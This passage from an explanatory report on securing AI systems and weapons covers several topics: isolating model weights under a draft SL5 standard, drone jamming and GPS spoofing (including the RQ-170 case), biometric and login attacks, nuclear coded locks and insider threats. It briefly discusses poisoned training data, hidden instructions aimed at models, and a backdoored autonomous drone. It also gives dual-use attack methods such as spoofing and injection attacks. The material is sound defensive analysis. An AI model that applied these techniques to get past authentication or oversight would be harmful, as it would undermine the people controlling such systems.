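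The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims for a much stricter form of isolation. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It means security that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft compares such an operation to 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, wrote the draft for data centres that hold the most advanced models. Nobody has to follow it, though NIST (2026) included a talk on it in a workshop on AI data-centre security.

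The draft requires a network with no outside connections, housed in radio-shielded rooms that have no wireless devices and, where safety codes permit, no windows. Encrypted links may connect several buildings on this network, but each link must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. The model's weights stay in smaller enclosed networks, each within a single building.

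Hardware must also limit how fast data can leave these smaller networks. The draft lets each organisation set the limit. At 100,000 bits a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about two and a half years. A speed limit works even if nobody recognises the malicious code or notices the theft, so it is more dependable than most defences against theft. But it would barely slow the theft of an encryption key, and it does not stop sabotage by code that doesn't need to send anything out.

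Training data and documents still have to come in. The draft requires a physically separate staging area, where software screens every incoming item for poisoned training data, hidden instructions and other attacks on models. People must then review what the software flags or cannot process, or at least a sample of it. Material the software wrongly passes may therefore enter without anyone reading it. Thiergart and colleagues admit that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem and that the best available methods are not enough against sophisticated attackers. They ask organisations to record which version of the software screened each item, so a better version can check it again later.

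They are also unsure whether anyone can protect long-distance links against a determined state. If nobody can, companies may have to carry data between sites on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model in several places.

### Jamming and distance

Shielding and air gaps suit buildings better than vehicles. A vehicle controlled by radio has to receive outside signals, so its owner has to worry about jamming.

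Radio power spreads out as it travels. At twice the distance the same power covers four times the area, so a receiver picks up only a quarter as much. In free space, with nothing to block or reflect the signals, the balance at a drone's receiver is:

Jammer power ÷ controller power = [(P_J × G_J) ÷ (P_C × G_C)] × (d_C ÷ d_J)²

P is the power a transmitter sends out, G is how strongly the antennas at both ends favour its signal, and d is the transmitter's distance from the drone. J marks the jammer and C marks the controller.

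Suppose the jammer and the controller have equal transmitters and antennas, and the jammer is 1 kilometre from the drone while the controller is 10 kilometres away. The part in square brackets is then 1, and (10 ÷ 1)² is 100, so the jammer's signal is 100 times (20 dB) stronger than the controller's when it reaches the drone. Hills and buildings change the result, and a jammer behind a ridge may have no effect.

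The same rule works against an owner who tries to jam a hijacker from farther away. If the hijacker is 1 kilometre from the drone and the owner's jammer is 10 kilometres away, the jammer needs 100 times the hijacker's power to match the strength of the hijacker's signal at the drone.

### Keeping the link and checking the commands

A *directional antenna* picks up signals mainly from one direction. If the drone's antenna is 20 dB more sensitive towards the controller than towards the jammer, it cancels the jammer's advantage in the example. The antenna doesn't help if the jammer is in the same direction as the controller.

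A *spread-spectrum* link uses a much wider range of frequencies than the message needs. In one version, the controller and the drone jump between channels in an order that only they know. With 1,000 channels, a jammer that doesn't know the order has to spread its power across all of them, which leaves a thousandth of it (30 dB less) on the channel in use. In the example, the controller's signal would then be ten times stronger than the jammer's. But if the jammer moves to within 100 metres of the drone, its advantage without channel hopping grows from 100 times to 10,000 times, so even with hopping its signal is ten times stronger than the controller's. These defences make jamming harder, but an enemy who gets close enough can still succeed.

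*Encryption* scrambles a message so that outsiders can't read it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* reports that militants in Iraq used off-the-shelf software in 2009 to download live video from American drones, which sent it unencrypted. The militants couldn't steer the drones, though.

Authentication stops outsiders from giving orders. The controller and the drone share a secret key, which the controller uses to compute a short code from each command and a number that goes up with each command. It sends the code with the command. The drone does the same calculation and discards any command whose code doesn't match. An enemy without the key can't produce a valid code for "fly east", and if they replay an old command, the drone rejects it because its number is out of date.

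Authentication does not protect against jamming, which buries the real command in noise and leaves the drone with nothing to check. A drone that rejects every false command can still lose contact with its owner. Authentication also doesn't help once an attacker has the key or is using the controller's own computer. The Viasat attackers in effect had that second kind of access when they sent genuine management commands to the modems.

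### False satellite signals

If the drone steers by satellite navigation, an attacker may not need to send commands and could instead replace the satellite signals with false ones, which is called *spoofing*. A GPS receiver works out its position from tiny differences in the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, and the format of civilian signals is public.

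In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe doing this to a small helicopter drone in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The drone was hovering about 60 feet above the ground, 620 metres from their transmitter. The transmitter copied the real satellite signals and lined up the copies with them to within a few metres at the drone's antenna. The copies were stronger than the real signals, so the receiver locked on to them. The team then shifted the copies to make the drone appear to be rising. The autopilot responded by descending, and a safety pilot stood by to keep the drone from going out of control.

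The team steered the drone without sending it any commands, so authenticating commands would not have helped. They had only partial control, since the safety pilot could intervene. They warn that steering a drone precisely is much harder than making it crash, because the attacker needs to know its true position to within metres at every moment.

Defenders can measure total signal power, which exposes a crude spoofer but not one whose signal is only slightly stronger than the satellites'. They can use several antennas to check that the signals come from different parts of the sky. Satellites can also sign their messages, much as a supplier signs software, and Europe's Galileo system began offering this as an official service in 2025. Signatures don't stop an attacker from recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them with a delay. Shepard and colleagues do not consider any of these defences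 foolproof.

### The captured RQ-170

The most famous claim of spoofing concerns an American RQ-170, a stealth surveillance drone flown by the CIA. According to the aviation news service AIN (2012), Iran announced on 4 December 2011 that it had taken control of the drone electronically and landed it largely intact 140 miles inside Iran. The US government said only that it had "lost contact" with one of its aircraft.

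The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* gives the most detailed account from the Iranian side. The unnamed engineer said that specialists jammed the drone's link to its operators, which forced it onto autopilot. He said they then sent false GPS signals so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan. By his account, they never had to break the encryption on its commands. He said the landing damaged the drone's underside because the site's altitude differed from the real base's by a few metres.

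American officials and experts doubted almost every step of Iran's account. A senior US official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous". Experts told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran's radar probably couldn't find a stealth drone at perhaps 40,000 feet, and that the drone's GPS signals were encrypted. Most thought it more likely that the drone had malfunctioned and glided to a rough landing. Shepard and colleagues also call Iran's claims highly questionable. They mention a conjecture that Iran got round the encryption by jamming the military signals, which made the drone fall back on civilian ones. Nobody has shown publicly that the RQ-170 would have switched to civilian signals.

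Iran's account is possible but unproven. Iran displayed the drone with its landing gear hidden behind banners, but damage to the underside wouldn't settle the matter, because both the altitude error the engineer described and a rough glide would have caused it. Iran argued that a crash would have done more harm to the rest of the aircraft, and American officials could not explain how it had survived so well. The test in New Mexico makes the last step of Iran's account more believable, but it used a civilian drone hovering within half a mile of the transmitter. If Iran's account is true, this was a takeover, because Iran chose where the drone landed and the drone's operators could not stop it.

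### When the link goes dead

The engineer's account depends on the drone having a response to losing its link. Most drones need one, and their designers or operators choose it in advance.

| Response to a lost link | When it suits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The route home is safe and navigation still works | False navigation signals lead the drone elsewhere |
| Land | The ground below is safe | The enemy collects the drone, or it lands on people |
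| Hold position | The interruption is short | The drone runs out of power or becomes an easy target |
| Continue the mission | The owner expects jamming and accepts the risk | The owner cannot call the drone back |

The choice matters most when somebody has hijacked the vehicle. Suppose a hijacker with a stolen key is flying an armed drone towards a city. The owner can jam the command link, but if the owner's commands use the same frequencies, jamming also blocks the order to turn back. The drone then follows its pre-set response to losing the link. If that response is to return to base, jamming may save the city. If it is to continue, or the hijacker has changed it to continue, jamming removes the last chance of recalling the drone.

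An owner can prepare for this by giving the drone a second link, on other frequencies and with its own key. The owner can also store the lost-link response where no radio command can change it. The researchers on the Little Bird helicopter did something similar by giving the helicopter a fixed limit on where it could fly. If the hijacker is using false GPS signals instead of commands, the owner could jam the satellite frequencies. This also blocks the real signals, so the drone would need another way to navigate.

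### Fibre and autonomy in Ukraine

Jamming became so common in Ukraine that both armies looked for drones that could work without radio. One solution is a small drone that unwinds an optical fibre behind it, often 10 to 20 kilometres long, and receives its commands through the fibre. It has no radio link to jam and gives off no control signal that an enemy could use to find it. A hijacker would have to get access to the fibre or the control station. The fibre adds weight, and because it can snag or break, the drone still needs a lost-link response.

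Another solution is to let the drone finish the attack on its own. The operator picks a target on the screen, and image-recognition software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the link during the final approach. When a cheap drone is seconds from its target, continuing is often the only sensible option for its owner, since landing or turning back would waste the attack.

Jamming is less useful against an autonomous drone, even for an owner who discovers that something has gone wrong. If the software mistakes an ambulance for a truck, or a backdoor has changed what it looks for, no one can send a correction. The risk grows the longer the drone operates on its own. A designer can limit this risk by making the drone disarm itself after a few minutes without contact or when it leaves a set area. If the drone is controlled through a fibre-optic cable, the operator can usually still call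 off the attack, but anyone who has captured the control station can also control the drone.

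## What a biometric match or an access code proves

A stranger who captures a drone's control station may still need a fingerprint, a card or a code before the station accepts any commands. These checks weaken the first premise of the argument for takeover, because they make a system harder to reach, and the third, because a command from someone without the right login should carry no authority. But passing a check does not prove that the right person chose to give the order.

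### Identity, permission and intent

Suppose someone at the control station orders the drone to strike a building. *Identification* means working out which person on file this is. *Authentication* means confirming that someone who claims to be Captain Reyes is Captain Reyes. *Authorisation* means deciding whether Captain Reyes may order a strike. *Intent* means that the captain actually wants to give this order.

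A biometric match shows only that a sample, such as a fingerprint scan, closely resembles a stored record. A correct code shows that someone knows the code, and a card shows that someone holds the card. The drone would therefore still obey Captain Reyes if the captain had changed sides or was giving orders at gunpoint.

### Error rates in the US standard

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), published as NIST standard SP 800-63B-4, sets out how people must prove their identity when they log in to US federal systems over a network. It does not cover entry to buildings, and it binds national security systems only if the officials responsible for them adopt it. A targeting system may therefore follow other rules, but the standard is a useful public guide to what proof of identity a government considers good enough.

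A sensor never captures exactly the same image twice, so the software gives each comparison a similarity score and accepts any score above a threshold. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons in which the system accepts the wrong person, and the *false non-match rate* is the share in which it rejects the right one. A higher threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

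The standard requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group. The previous version allowed 1 in 1,000, according to the trade news site Biometric Update. The standard also recommends that systems reject the right person less than 5% of the time and accept fake samples less than 7% of the time. It forbids voice comparison and allows other biometrics only together with a physical object, such as a card or a phone.

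The effect of these percentages depends on how an organisation uses the system. If 1,000 staff log in each morning and the system wrongly rejects 5% of them, 50 people have to try again. Most will get in on the second attempt, but someone with worn fingertips may fail every day. The standard therefore requires an alternative that does not use biometrics. An attacker can use the alternative too, so the login is only as secure as the weaker of the two methods.

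Authentication compares a sample with one record, while identification compares it with all of them. With 10,000 records and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance that a stranger matches at least one record is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

if the comparisons are independent. A gate camera that searched the whole staff file for each face would often admit strangers under somebody else's name. A card avoids this problem because it tells the system which single record to check.

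The false match rate also describes an impostor who makes no effort, such as a thief who puts their own finger on the reader. An attacker with a moulded copy of the right finger does much better. At the 7% ceiling, a fake is 700 times as likely to succeed as a random impostor at 1 in 10,000. Five independent tries would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.93^5 ≈ 30%

The standard allows five failures in a row before the system must impose delays, or ten if it has adequate detection of fakes. Ten independent tries would raise the chance to about 52%.

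Real tries are rarely independent, though. A mould that is too smooth will probably fail for the same reason every time. In the extreme case, 7% of moulds always work and the rest never do, so five tries with one mould have the same 7% chance of success as a single try. An attacker who makes five moulds from different materials would have a chance closer to 30%, but would also have to steal the card.

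### Fakes in front of the sensor and behind it

A *presentation attack* means showing the sensor a fake, such as a moulded fingerprint, a mask or a photograph. Attackers can often get what they need without the victim noticing, by photographing a face in the street, lifting a fingerprint from a glass, or capturing an iris with a high-resolution camera. For this reason, Temoshok and colleagues say biometrics are not secrets. Detectors look for signs of a live person, such as depth, skin texture or small movements. The standard requires these detectors for face recognition and recommends them for fingerprints and irises.

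A detector that rejected every sample would never accept a fake, but it would also lock out every genuine user. The international standard for testing detectors now includes a measure that combines accepted fakes with rejected genuine samples, as Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR* explains. A supplier that quotes only its success against fakes has left out how often its detector rejects genuine samples.

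Small tests also limit how much a good score means. The revision history in FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from an industry group that certifies login products, shows that an early draft raised the number of people in its fake-sample tests from four to ten. If testers copy the fingerprints of ten people and every copy fails, they can be 95% confident only that the attack would work on fewer than about 26% of people. Making more copies of the same ten people's fingerprints adds less evidence than it seems to, because those copies are likely to fail for similar reasons. Meier, commenting for the face-recognition company FaceTec on a draft of the NIST standard, quoted a ceiling of 15% for accepted fakes and urged NIST to require zero. NIST settled on 7%. No finite test could have shown that a product met a limit of zero.

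An *injection attack* bypasses the sensor. Malicious code on a phone or computer replaces the camera's picture with a file, so the system receives a perfect image of Captain Reyes with nobody in front of the camera. A detector that looks for the edge of a mask will find nothing, because there is no mask. The defence is to authenticate the sensor, for example by having it sign what it sends, so that the system can reject pictures from any other source. The system may still accept a picture from a genuine camera that the attacker has pointed at a screen.

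An attacker can show the camera a *deepfake*, a convincing AI-generated imitation of a real person, or bypass the camera and feed the video directly into the system. Newer deepfakes can turn their heads or speak on request. Voices are also easy to imitate, which is probably one reason for the ban on voice comparison. In 2025, someone impersonated Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in AI-generated voice and text messages to several officials, including three foreign ministers.

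There is little independent public evidence on how well the defences work. In 2023 NIST published tests of 82 programs that detect fake faces. Accuracy varied widely with the program and the type of fake, and the tests covered only presentation attacks, not injection. iProov (2025), which sells face verification, reports that its product passed an accredited laboratory's injection test against deepfakes and forged media in September 2025. It gives no error rates, so a buyer can't compare the result with the 7% ceiling. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, a certification body, has added detection of injection attacks to its criteria, so more results may follow.

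### The fingerprints nobody can replace

Hackers stole records on 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency. They took the fingerprints of about 5.6 million of those people, a figure revised up from 1.1 million, according to OPM (2015). The victims had applied for or received security clearances, PBS reported, and officials believed the theft was Chinese espionage. China's president, Xi Jinping, denied that his government was responsible.

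People can easily change their passwords but not their fingerprints (Fortune, 2015). A victim of fingerprint theft could register a different finger, but only if the thieves did not have that print too. Some systems store a transformed version of a fingerprint that the owner can cancel and replace. Temoshok and colleagues say that few such products are available, and these products would not help once a thief has the original print.

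OPM said in 2015 that the ability to misuse the fingerprints was limited but could grow as technology improved. To log in with one, a thief would have to make a convincing copy or inject the data, and would usually need the victim's card as well. The stolen prints could do harm more directly by identifying people, which requires no forgery. MPR News' *OPM now says more than 5 million fingerprints were stolen in cyberattack* (2015) reported that officials worried the prints could expose intelligence agents, though they had seen no evidence of this. For example, if an agent traveling under a false name gave a fingerprint at a border, it could match a stolen record.

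The theft is a strong argument against keeping biometrics in one central database. Temoshok and colleagues recommend comparing the sample on the user's own device instead. A thief would then have to steal records one device at a time.

### Passwords, one-time codes and smart cards

Unlike a fingerprint, an access code can be random, and its owner can replace it. If a system allows 100 guesses, the standard's upper limit, an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random six-digit code. Codes that people choose themselves are much weaker, since many will choose 123456 unless the system forbids it.

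Most attackers would rather steal a code than guess it. In *phishing*, they lure the user to a fake login page. This can work even against a *one-time code*, which an app or a small device generates for a single login. The code soon expires, but the fake page can pass it and the password to the real site within seconds, logging the attacker in.

Smart cards prevent this with a private key that never leaves the card. The real site sends a random number, called a challenge, and the card signs it together with details of the connection. The site checks the signature with the matching public key. If a fake site in the middle passes on the challenge, the signature covers the connection to the fake site, so the real site rejects it even if the user notices nothing wrong. The US military's common access card can work this way. Security keys for websites give similar protection by tying each login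 to the site's name. The standard requires federal agencies to make their staff and contractors use methods that resist phishing.

An infected computer is harder to defend against. Malicious code can't copy the card's key, but it can use a connected card to sign an attacker's login. Cards and security keys that require a button press for each login make this more difficult, but the code can still send its own commands once the user has logged in. For dangerous orders, a better defence is a separate device that displays each order on its own screen before signing it.

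| Login method | Against a fake login page | Against an infected computer |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Fails, and the attacker can reuse it | Fails, and the attacker can reuse it |
| One-time code | Fails if the attacker passes it on quickly | Fails if the attacker uses it first or waits for the login |
| Approval on a phone | Fails if the user approves the attacker's request | Does not protect commands sent after login |
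| Card or key that signs a challenge | Resists the attack | Protects the key, but not the commands sent after login |

An attacker who can't defeat a card can try to get one. If a help desk replaces lost cards after a persuasive phone call, an attacker can obtain a working card without breaking its cryptography. A user can also lend a card and its code to an accomplice. Temoshok and colleagues concede that authentication can do virtually nothing about a user who deliberately helps an attacker.

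### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for an access code, because millions could die if the lock opens for the wrong person, and a country could be unable to retaliate if it doesn't open for the right one. The US Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) therefore requires protection against both unauthorised use and "denial of authorized use". It also requires checks for parts and codes that someone has corrupted, since malicious content in a component could override the lock.

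A *permissive action link* is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. In *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin explains that the United States originally wanted these locks to keep control of weapons stationed with its allies, and to make weapons near the front line useless to Soviet forces that captured them. They were not originally meant to stop rogue American officers. Designers put the lock behind a tamper-resistant barrier so that a thief could not simply wire round it. Later versions also disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

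American nuclear weapons also contain a switch that responds to what engineers call a signal of human intent. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes the signal as a particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses. The weapon can't store the pattern, so a person has to enter it, and any other pattern makes the switch lock up. The switch is mainly a safety device. The correct pattern shows that the signal didn't come from lightning or a short circuit, but not that the president ordered the attack or that the person who entered the pattern did so willingly.

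The missile or aircraft that carries the weapon also has its own controls. Crews need codes from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command to enable and launch the land-based Minuteman III missile, according to the U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button*. A crew without the enabling code can't get the missile to accept a launch command.

All these codes offer the most protection before a president orders an attack. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks argues that the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike. Once a crew has received a working code, the code no longer stops that crew from using the weapons it unlocks. The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes the controls as meant to "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. Delay may be enough if soldiers can recapture a stolen weapon in time.

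Britain has relied more on people and procedures. Its Trident missiles have no permissive action links, and the authority to fire them comes from the prime minister through the Royal Navy's chain of command, according to the UK Defence Journal. Schneier (2007), in *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod*, wrote that until 1998 a person could arm some British nuclear bombs with a bicycle-lock key and no code, although he added that most of the security was procedural. A missile on a hidden submarine is much harder to capture than a bomb at a base near the front line, so the case for a code lock is weaker, but without one, more depends on the crew's loyalty.

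### Was the code ever 00000000?

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the code for unlocking Minuteman missiles had been eight zeros until 1977. But the Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied with official documents. A 1973 technical manual stated that the code switches in the launch centre would be set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". Crews could have changed the zeros before a launch, but Blair found no step for doing so in the launch checklist, and the 1978 version added one. An official history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, also described a 1977 programme to remove the enabling code from the launch centres and send it with the launch order instead.

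The documents strongly support Blair's main point, that before 1977 the crews already had everything they needed to unlock the missiles. They support the exact digits less firmly, though Blair said that he and thousands of other former crew members remembered them. Where the code was kept matters more than its digits, because a random number written on the wall of the launch centre would have restrained the crew no better than zeros.

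HuffPost objected that launching a missile also required keys, safes and verified launch codes. This is true, but the crew controlled those safeguards. The verified codes let an honest crew confirm that an order was genuine, but they would not have physically stopped a crew that wanted to launch without an order. The keys were meant to require two people, but that protection was doubtful. *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025) relays accounts that launch officers had worked out how to turn both keys alone with a spoon and a piece of string.

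Blair thought that the Air Force had cared more about launching quickly than about preventing an unauthorised launch. The change in 1977 also came about because the Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer launch officers, which meant each two-person crew would be on duty more often. To give the crews some relief, the Air Force decided to let one officer sleep during a shift, so it needed a technical safeguard against an unauthorised launch by the officer who was awake.

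If an AI targeting system's software stored the code for releasing weapons, an attacker who took over the software would also have the code. The code would offer much more protection if it came from outside the system and the weapon checked it without relying on the targeting software.

### Codes for people under threat

An ordinary code still works when someone is forced to enter it at gunpoint. A *duress code* is a second code that appears to work normally but silently alerts guards. Some burglar alarms have one, and a fingerprint reader can do the same by using one particular finger as the duress signal.

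The attacker must not be able to tell the duress code from the real one, so the system has to respond believably. An office computer could open a set of harmless files. A weapon is harder, because the attacker will soon notice if it does not fire. The designer could make the weapon show a plausible fault, but a frightened attacker might then hurt the officer. An attacker who knows that duress codes exist may also demand the real one and threaten the officer's family if guards appear.

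False alarms are another problem. If 5,000 officers each logged in twice a day and entered the duress code by mistake once in every 100,000 logins, the guards would get a false alarm about every ten days, and might go years without a real one. They would be tempted to respond less urgently. Duress codes that differ from the real code by several digits would be entered by mistake less often, but they are harder to remember under stress.

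### Checking again during a session

A login shows who was at the keyboard when the session began. If Captain Reyes walks away without logging out, the next person to sit down can act with the captain's authority. At its highest level of assurance, the standard requires a new login at least every 12 hours and recommends one after 15 minutes without activity, which still leaves a passer-by more than enough time to send an order.

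A camera could instead check the user's face once a minute, or 480 times in an eight-hour shift. With a false rejection rate of 5%, it would lock out the right person about 24 times per shift. The designer could require three failures in a row before the screen locks. If the failures were independent, this would cut wrongful lockouts to about one every 17 shifts, but it would give an intruder about three minutes of access. In practice the failures would cluster, because poor lighting that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next.

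Temoshok and colleagues also describe monitoring a user's location, typing rhythm and pattern of work during a session. These signals may reveal a clumsy impostor, but many of them stay the same if malicious code sends commands from the captain's own computer. It makes more sense to require the card and its code again for each dangerous command that is hard to reverse. If the check covered more commands than that, the captain might start approving them out of habit.

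AI agents make it harder to tell whether a person is present. An agent often works with an *access token*, a digital pass that lets a program use services on a person's behalf. According to the standard, a token may remain valid long after the person has left, and a service must not treat the token alone as a sign that the person is there. If an agent sends an order at 3 a.m. with Captain Reyes's token, the order may carry the captain's name even though the captain is asleep.

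## Authorised people who misuse their access

The order sent at 3 a.m. from Captain Reyes's account may also come from Captain Reyes, working for the enemy. The card, fingerprint and code are then all genuine, so the login checks correctly confirm the captain's identity but don't reveal the misuse. Insiders, including contractors and suppliers' staff, don't need to break in, and they are often authorised to give commands that can do harm. Defences against them therefore limit what one person can do alone, or make misuse easier to notice.

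### Four kinds of insider

A malicious insider chooses to do harm, perhaps for money or out of conviction. A coerced insider acts under threat, and a careless one makes a mistake, such as plugging in an infected drive. An impersonated insider is an employee whose credentials somebody else is using. All four can leave the same log entry, a valid command from the captain's account, but they require different checks.

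| Insider | Checks that help | How the checks can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Narrow permissions, a second approver, monitoring | The person knows what the monitors look for |
| Coerced | A second approver, a duress code | The attacker threatens both approvers |
| Careless | Narrow permissions, a second approver, training | The second approver makes the same mistake |
| Impersonated | Cards that resist phishing, repeated checks | The employee lends out the card |

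*Vetting*, which means checking people's backgrounds before and after they receive access, mainly helps against the first two. It may reveal a debt or a secret that a foreign intelligence service could exploit. It does little to prevent honest mistakes, and it can fail completely if the person who passes it is not the person who does the work. In 2025 a Maryland man pleaded guilty after letting somebody in China do his remote software job, which included work on a contract for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

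### Administrators who can open everything

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at a National Security Agency site in Hawaii, copied a vast number of classified documents and gave some of them to journalists. He had worked as a systems administrator, a job that gives broad access to files and an ordinary reason to move them. Many people think his disclosures were justified, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorise the phone-records programme he revealed. But an administrator working for an enemy could have used the same access.

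*Least privilege* means giving each account only the access that its owner's work requires. For example, an administrator can back up an encrypted file without the key to read it. *Separation of duties* divides a dangerous task so that nobody can complete it alone. One person might run the servers while another controls the encryption keys, and neither could edit the logs.

Separation fails if one person can obtain another's credentials. According to an NSA memo that reached the press in 2014, a civilian colleague typed his password at Snowden's computer and Snowden captured it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords.

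After the leak, the NSA's director said that some administrators' work would require two people to be present, and that the agency would cut the number of administrators by about 90%. Three years later, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access. That same month, August 2016, the FBI arrested another NSA contractor, Harold Martin, who had been taking classified material home for about two decades.

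Logs can deter administrators only if administrators can't rewrite them. In a *hash chain*, each log entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. An administrator with full control could recalculate the whole chain, so the computer has to regularly send its latest fingerprint to a machine that somebody else runs. A rewritten chain won't match the fingerprints stored there. The chain protects only what the computer recorded, and an administrator who can turn off logging may still leave a gap, though the gap will be visible.

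### Warnings that went nowhere

Jack Teixeira, an airman who did IT work for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents, including some about the war in Ukraine, on the chat service Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and he is serving a 15-year sentence. The Air Force's inspector general found that colleagues had noticed his behaviour well before the arrest. In September 2022 someone saw him taking notes on classified intelligence, and his supervisors told him to stop. A few months later, a colleague saw him viewing intelligence unrelated to his job.

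Some of the people who knew the most held back details from security officials on purpose, partly because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general thought that a full report would probably have shortened the leak by several months. The unit had encouraged its IT staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. It also didn't monitor what people printed. Better software might have caught the printing, but the most useful warning came from people who sat near the leaker, and the unit did not act on it properly.

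In May 2025, federal prosecutors charged an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider-threat division, which looks for disloyal staff, with trying to pass secrets to a friendly foreign government. In a sworn statement, the FBI alleges that he copied classified information by hand over several days and left it on a thumb drive in a Virginia park. The FBI says it began investigating when it learned that he had emailed an offer to the foreign government.

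If that account is right, writing by hand would not have triggered an alarm for large file transfers. A specialist in insider threats might also know which actions set off alarms. An agency can reduce this problem by having a separate office monitor the staff who run its monitoring, though people in that office could also misuse their access.

### The two-person rule

Suppose that 1 cleared person in 10,000 is malicious, and that a drone strike requires one officer to propose it and another to approve it. If the two officers' loyalties are independent, the chance that both are malicious is

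1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

A million people would include about 100 malicious ones. If the million worked in 500,000 fixed pairs, the expected number of pairs in which both people were malicious would be 0.005, so there would very probably be none. Requiring two people also helps with coercion, because an attacker has to threaten both, and with careless errors, because the second person might spot them.

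The calculation depends heavily on the two officers being independent of each other, and a malicious officer has a strong motive to win over their partner. If 1% of malicious officers recruited their partner, both officers would be malicious in about 1 pair in 500,000, 200 times as many as if they were independent. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who sold secrets to the Soviet Union for about 17 years, recruited a friend, his brother and his son. Assigning partners at random shortly before a shift makes recruitment harder, but it can't prevent a senior officer from pressuring a junior one.

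Officers may also share credentials for convenience, which would let a malicious officer act as both members of a pair. If the members of 1 pair in 50 can use each other's cards and codes, the chance that a random pair has this weakness and at least one malicious member is about 2/10,000 × 1/50, or 1 in 250,000.

Routine approval does the most damage in this example. If the second officer approves half of all requests without reading them, a malicious first officer needs no accomplice and succeeds about half the time. The chance that the first officer is malicious and gets a given request through is then 1 in 20,000, which is 5,000 times the ideal figure. The rates are invented, but the example shows why an organisation should measure how carefully people approve requests before it relies on two-person approval.

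Computers can enforce similar rules for larger groups. In a *multi-key* system, each key-holder signs with a private key, and the machine acts only if it receives enough valid signatures, such as from any three of five people. Under the same assumptions, the chance that at least three of the five are malicious is about 1 in 100 billion. The practical benefit is probably that enough people can be reached when needed. If each person is reachable 95% of the time, two named officers are both reachable about 90% of the time, whereas at least three of the five are reachable 99.9% of the time. A single key-holder also can't block a necessary order.

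Another method splits one key into shares, so that any three can rebuild it but two reveal nothing about it. However, the complete key is on one computer while it is being rebuilt, and malicious code there could copy it. Separate signatures avoid this risk because they don't require rebuilding a key.

Because collecting signatures takes time, this kind of approval suits decisions that people can make in advance, such as installing a new model or changing the area in which a drone may fly. It is too slow for a system that has to shoot down a missile within seconds.

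### Whether vetting and monitoring work

The United States used to reinvestigate people with security clearances every five or ten years. It has largely replaced this with *continuous vetting*, in which computers regularly check criminal, financial and other records. This should reveal an arrest or a bankruptcy much sooner, but those records don't show a change in someone's political convictions or a decision to show off to friends online.

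A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2003 that polygraph (lie detector) tests were too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two while spying for Moscow.

Software that monitors what staff do on their computers is harder to judge, because governments publicise some of the insiders they catch, but nobody can count the ones they miss, and agencies rarely publish how many loyal people their systems flag. Since malicious staff are rare, false alarms will greatly outnumber real ones even if the software is quite accurate. Monitoring is probably most useful for checking a specific suspicion and working out afterwards what somebody took. The famous cases offer less evidence that it can find unsuspected spies, but they are a biased sample, because an insider whom software stopped early would seldom become famous.

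Monitoring and investigating staff can do serious harm. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had used monitoring software on scientists it suspected of leaking, and captured messages they wrote to their lawyers and members of Congress. Investigators can also suspect the wrong person. The FBI spent years investigating Brian Kelley, a loyal CIA officer, for spying done by one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen.

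Mistrust can weaken security as well as morale. Teixeira's colleagues kept quiet partly because they expected security officials to overreact, so a harsher system might have led to even fewer reports. Staff would have more reason to report a concern if the first response were a quiet, temporary limit on the person's access and a fair investigation, with punishment only afterwards, if necessary.

### Digital escorts

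Suppliers' staff can have as much access as a government's own administrators. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud computers, which hold sensitive but unclassified data. The engineers were not supposed to access the systems directly, so they sent commands to "digital escorts", American citizens with security clearances, who entered the commands for them.

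This was formally a two-person rule, but many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised, and some earned little more than the minimum wage. An escort who can't tell a repair from a backdoor offers little protection. ProPublica described a vulnerability but did not identify an attack that had used it. Microsoft said that the arrangement followed government requirements.

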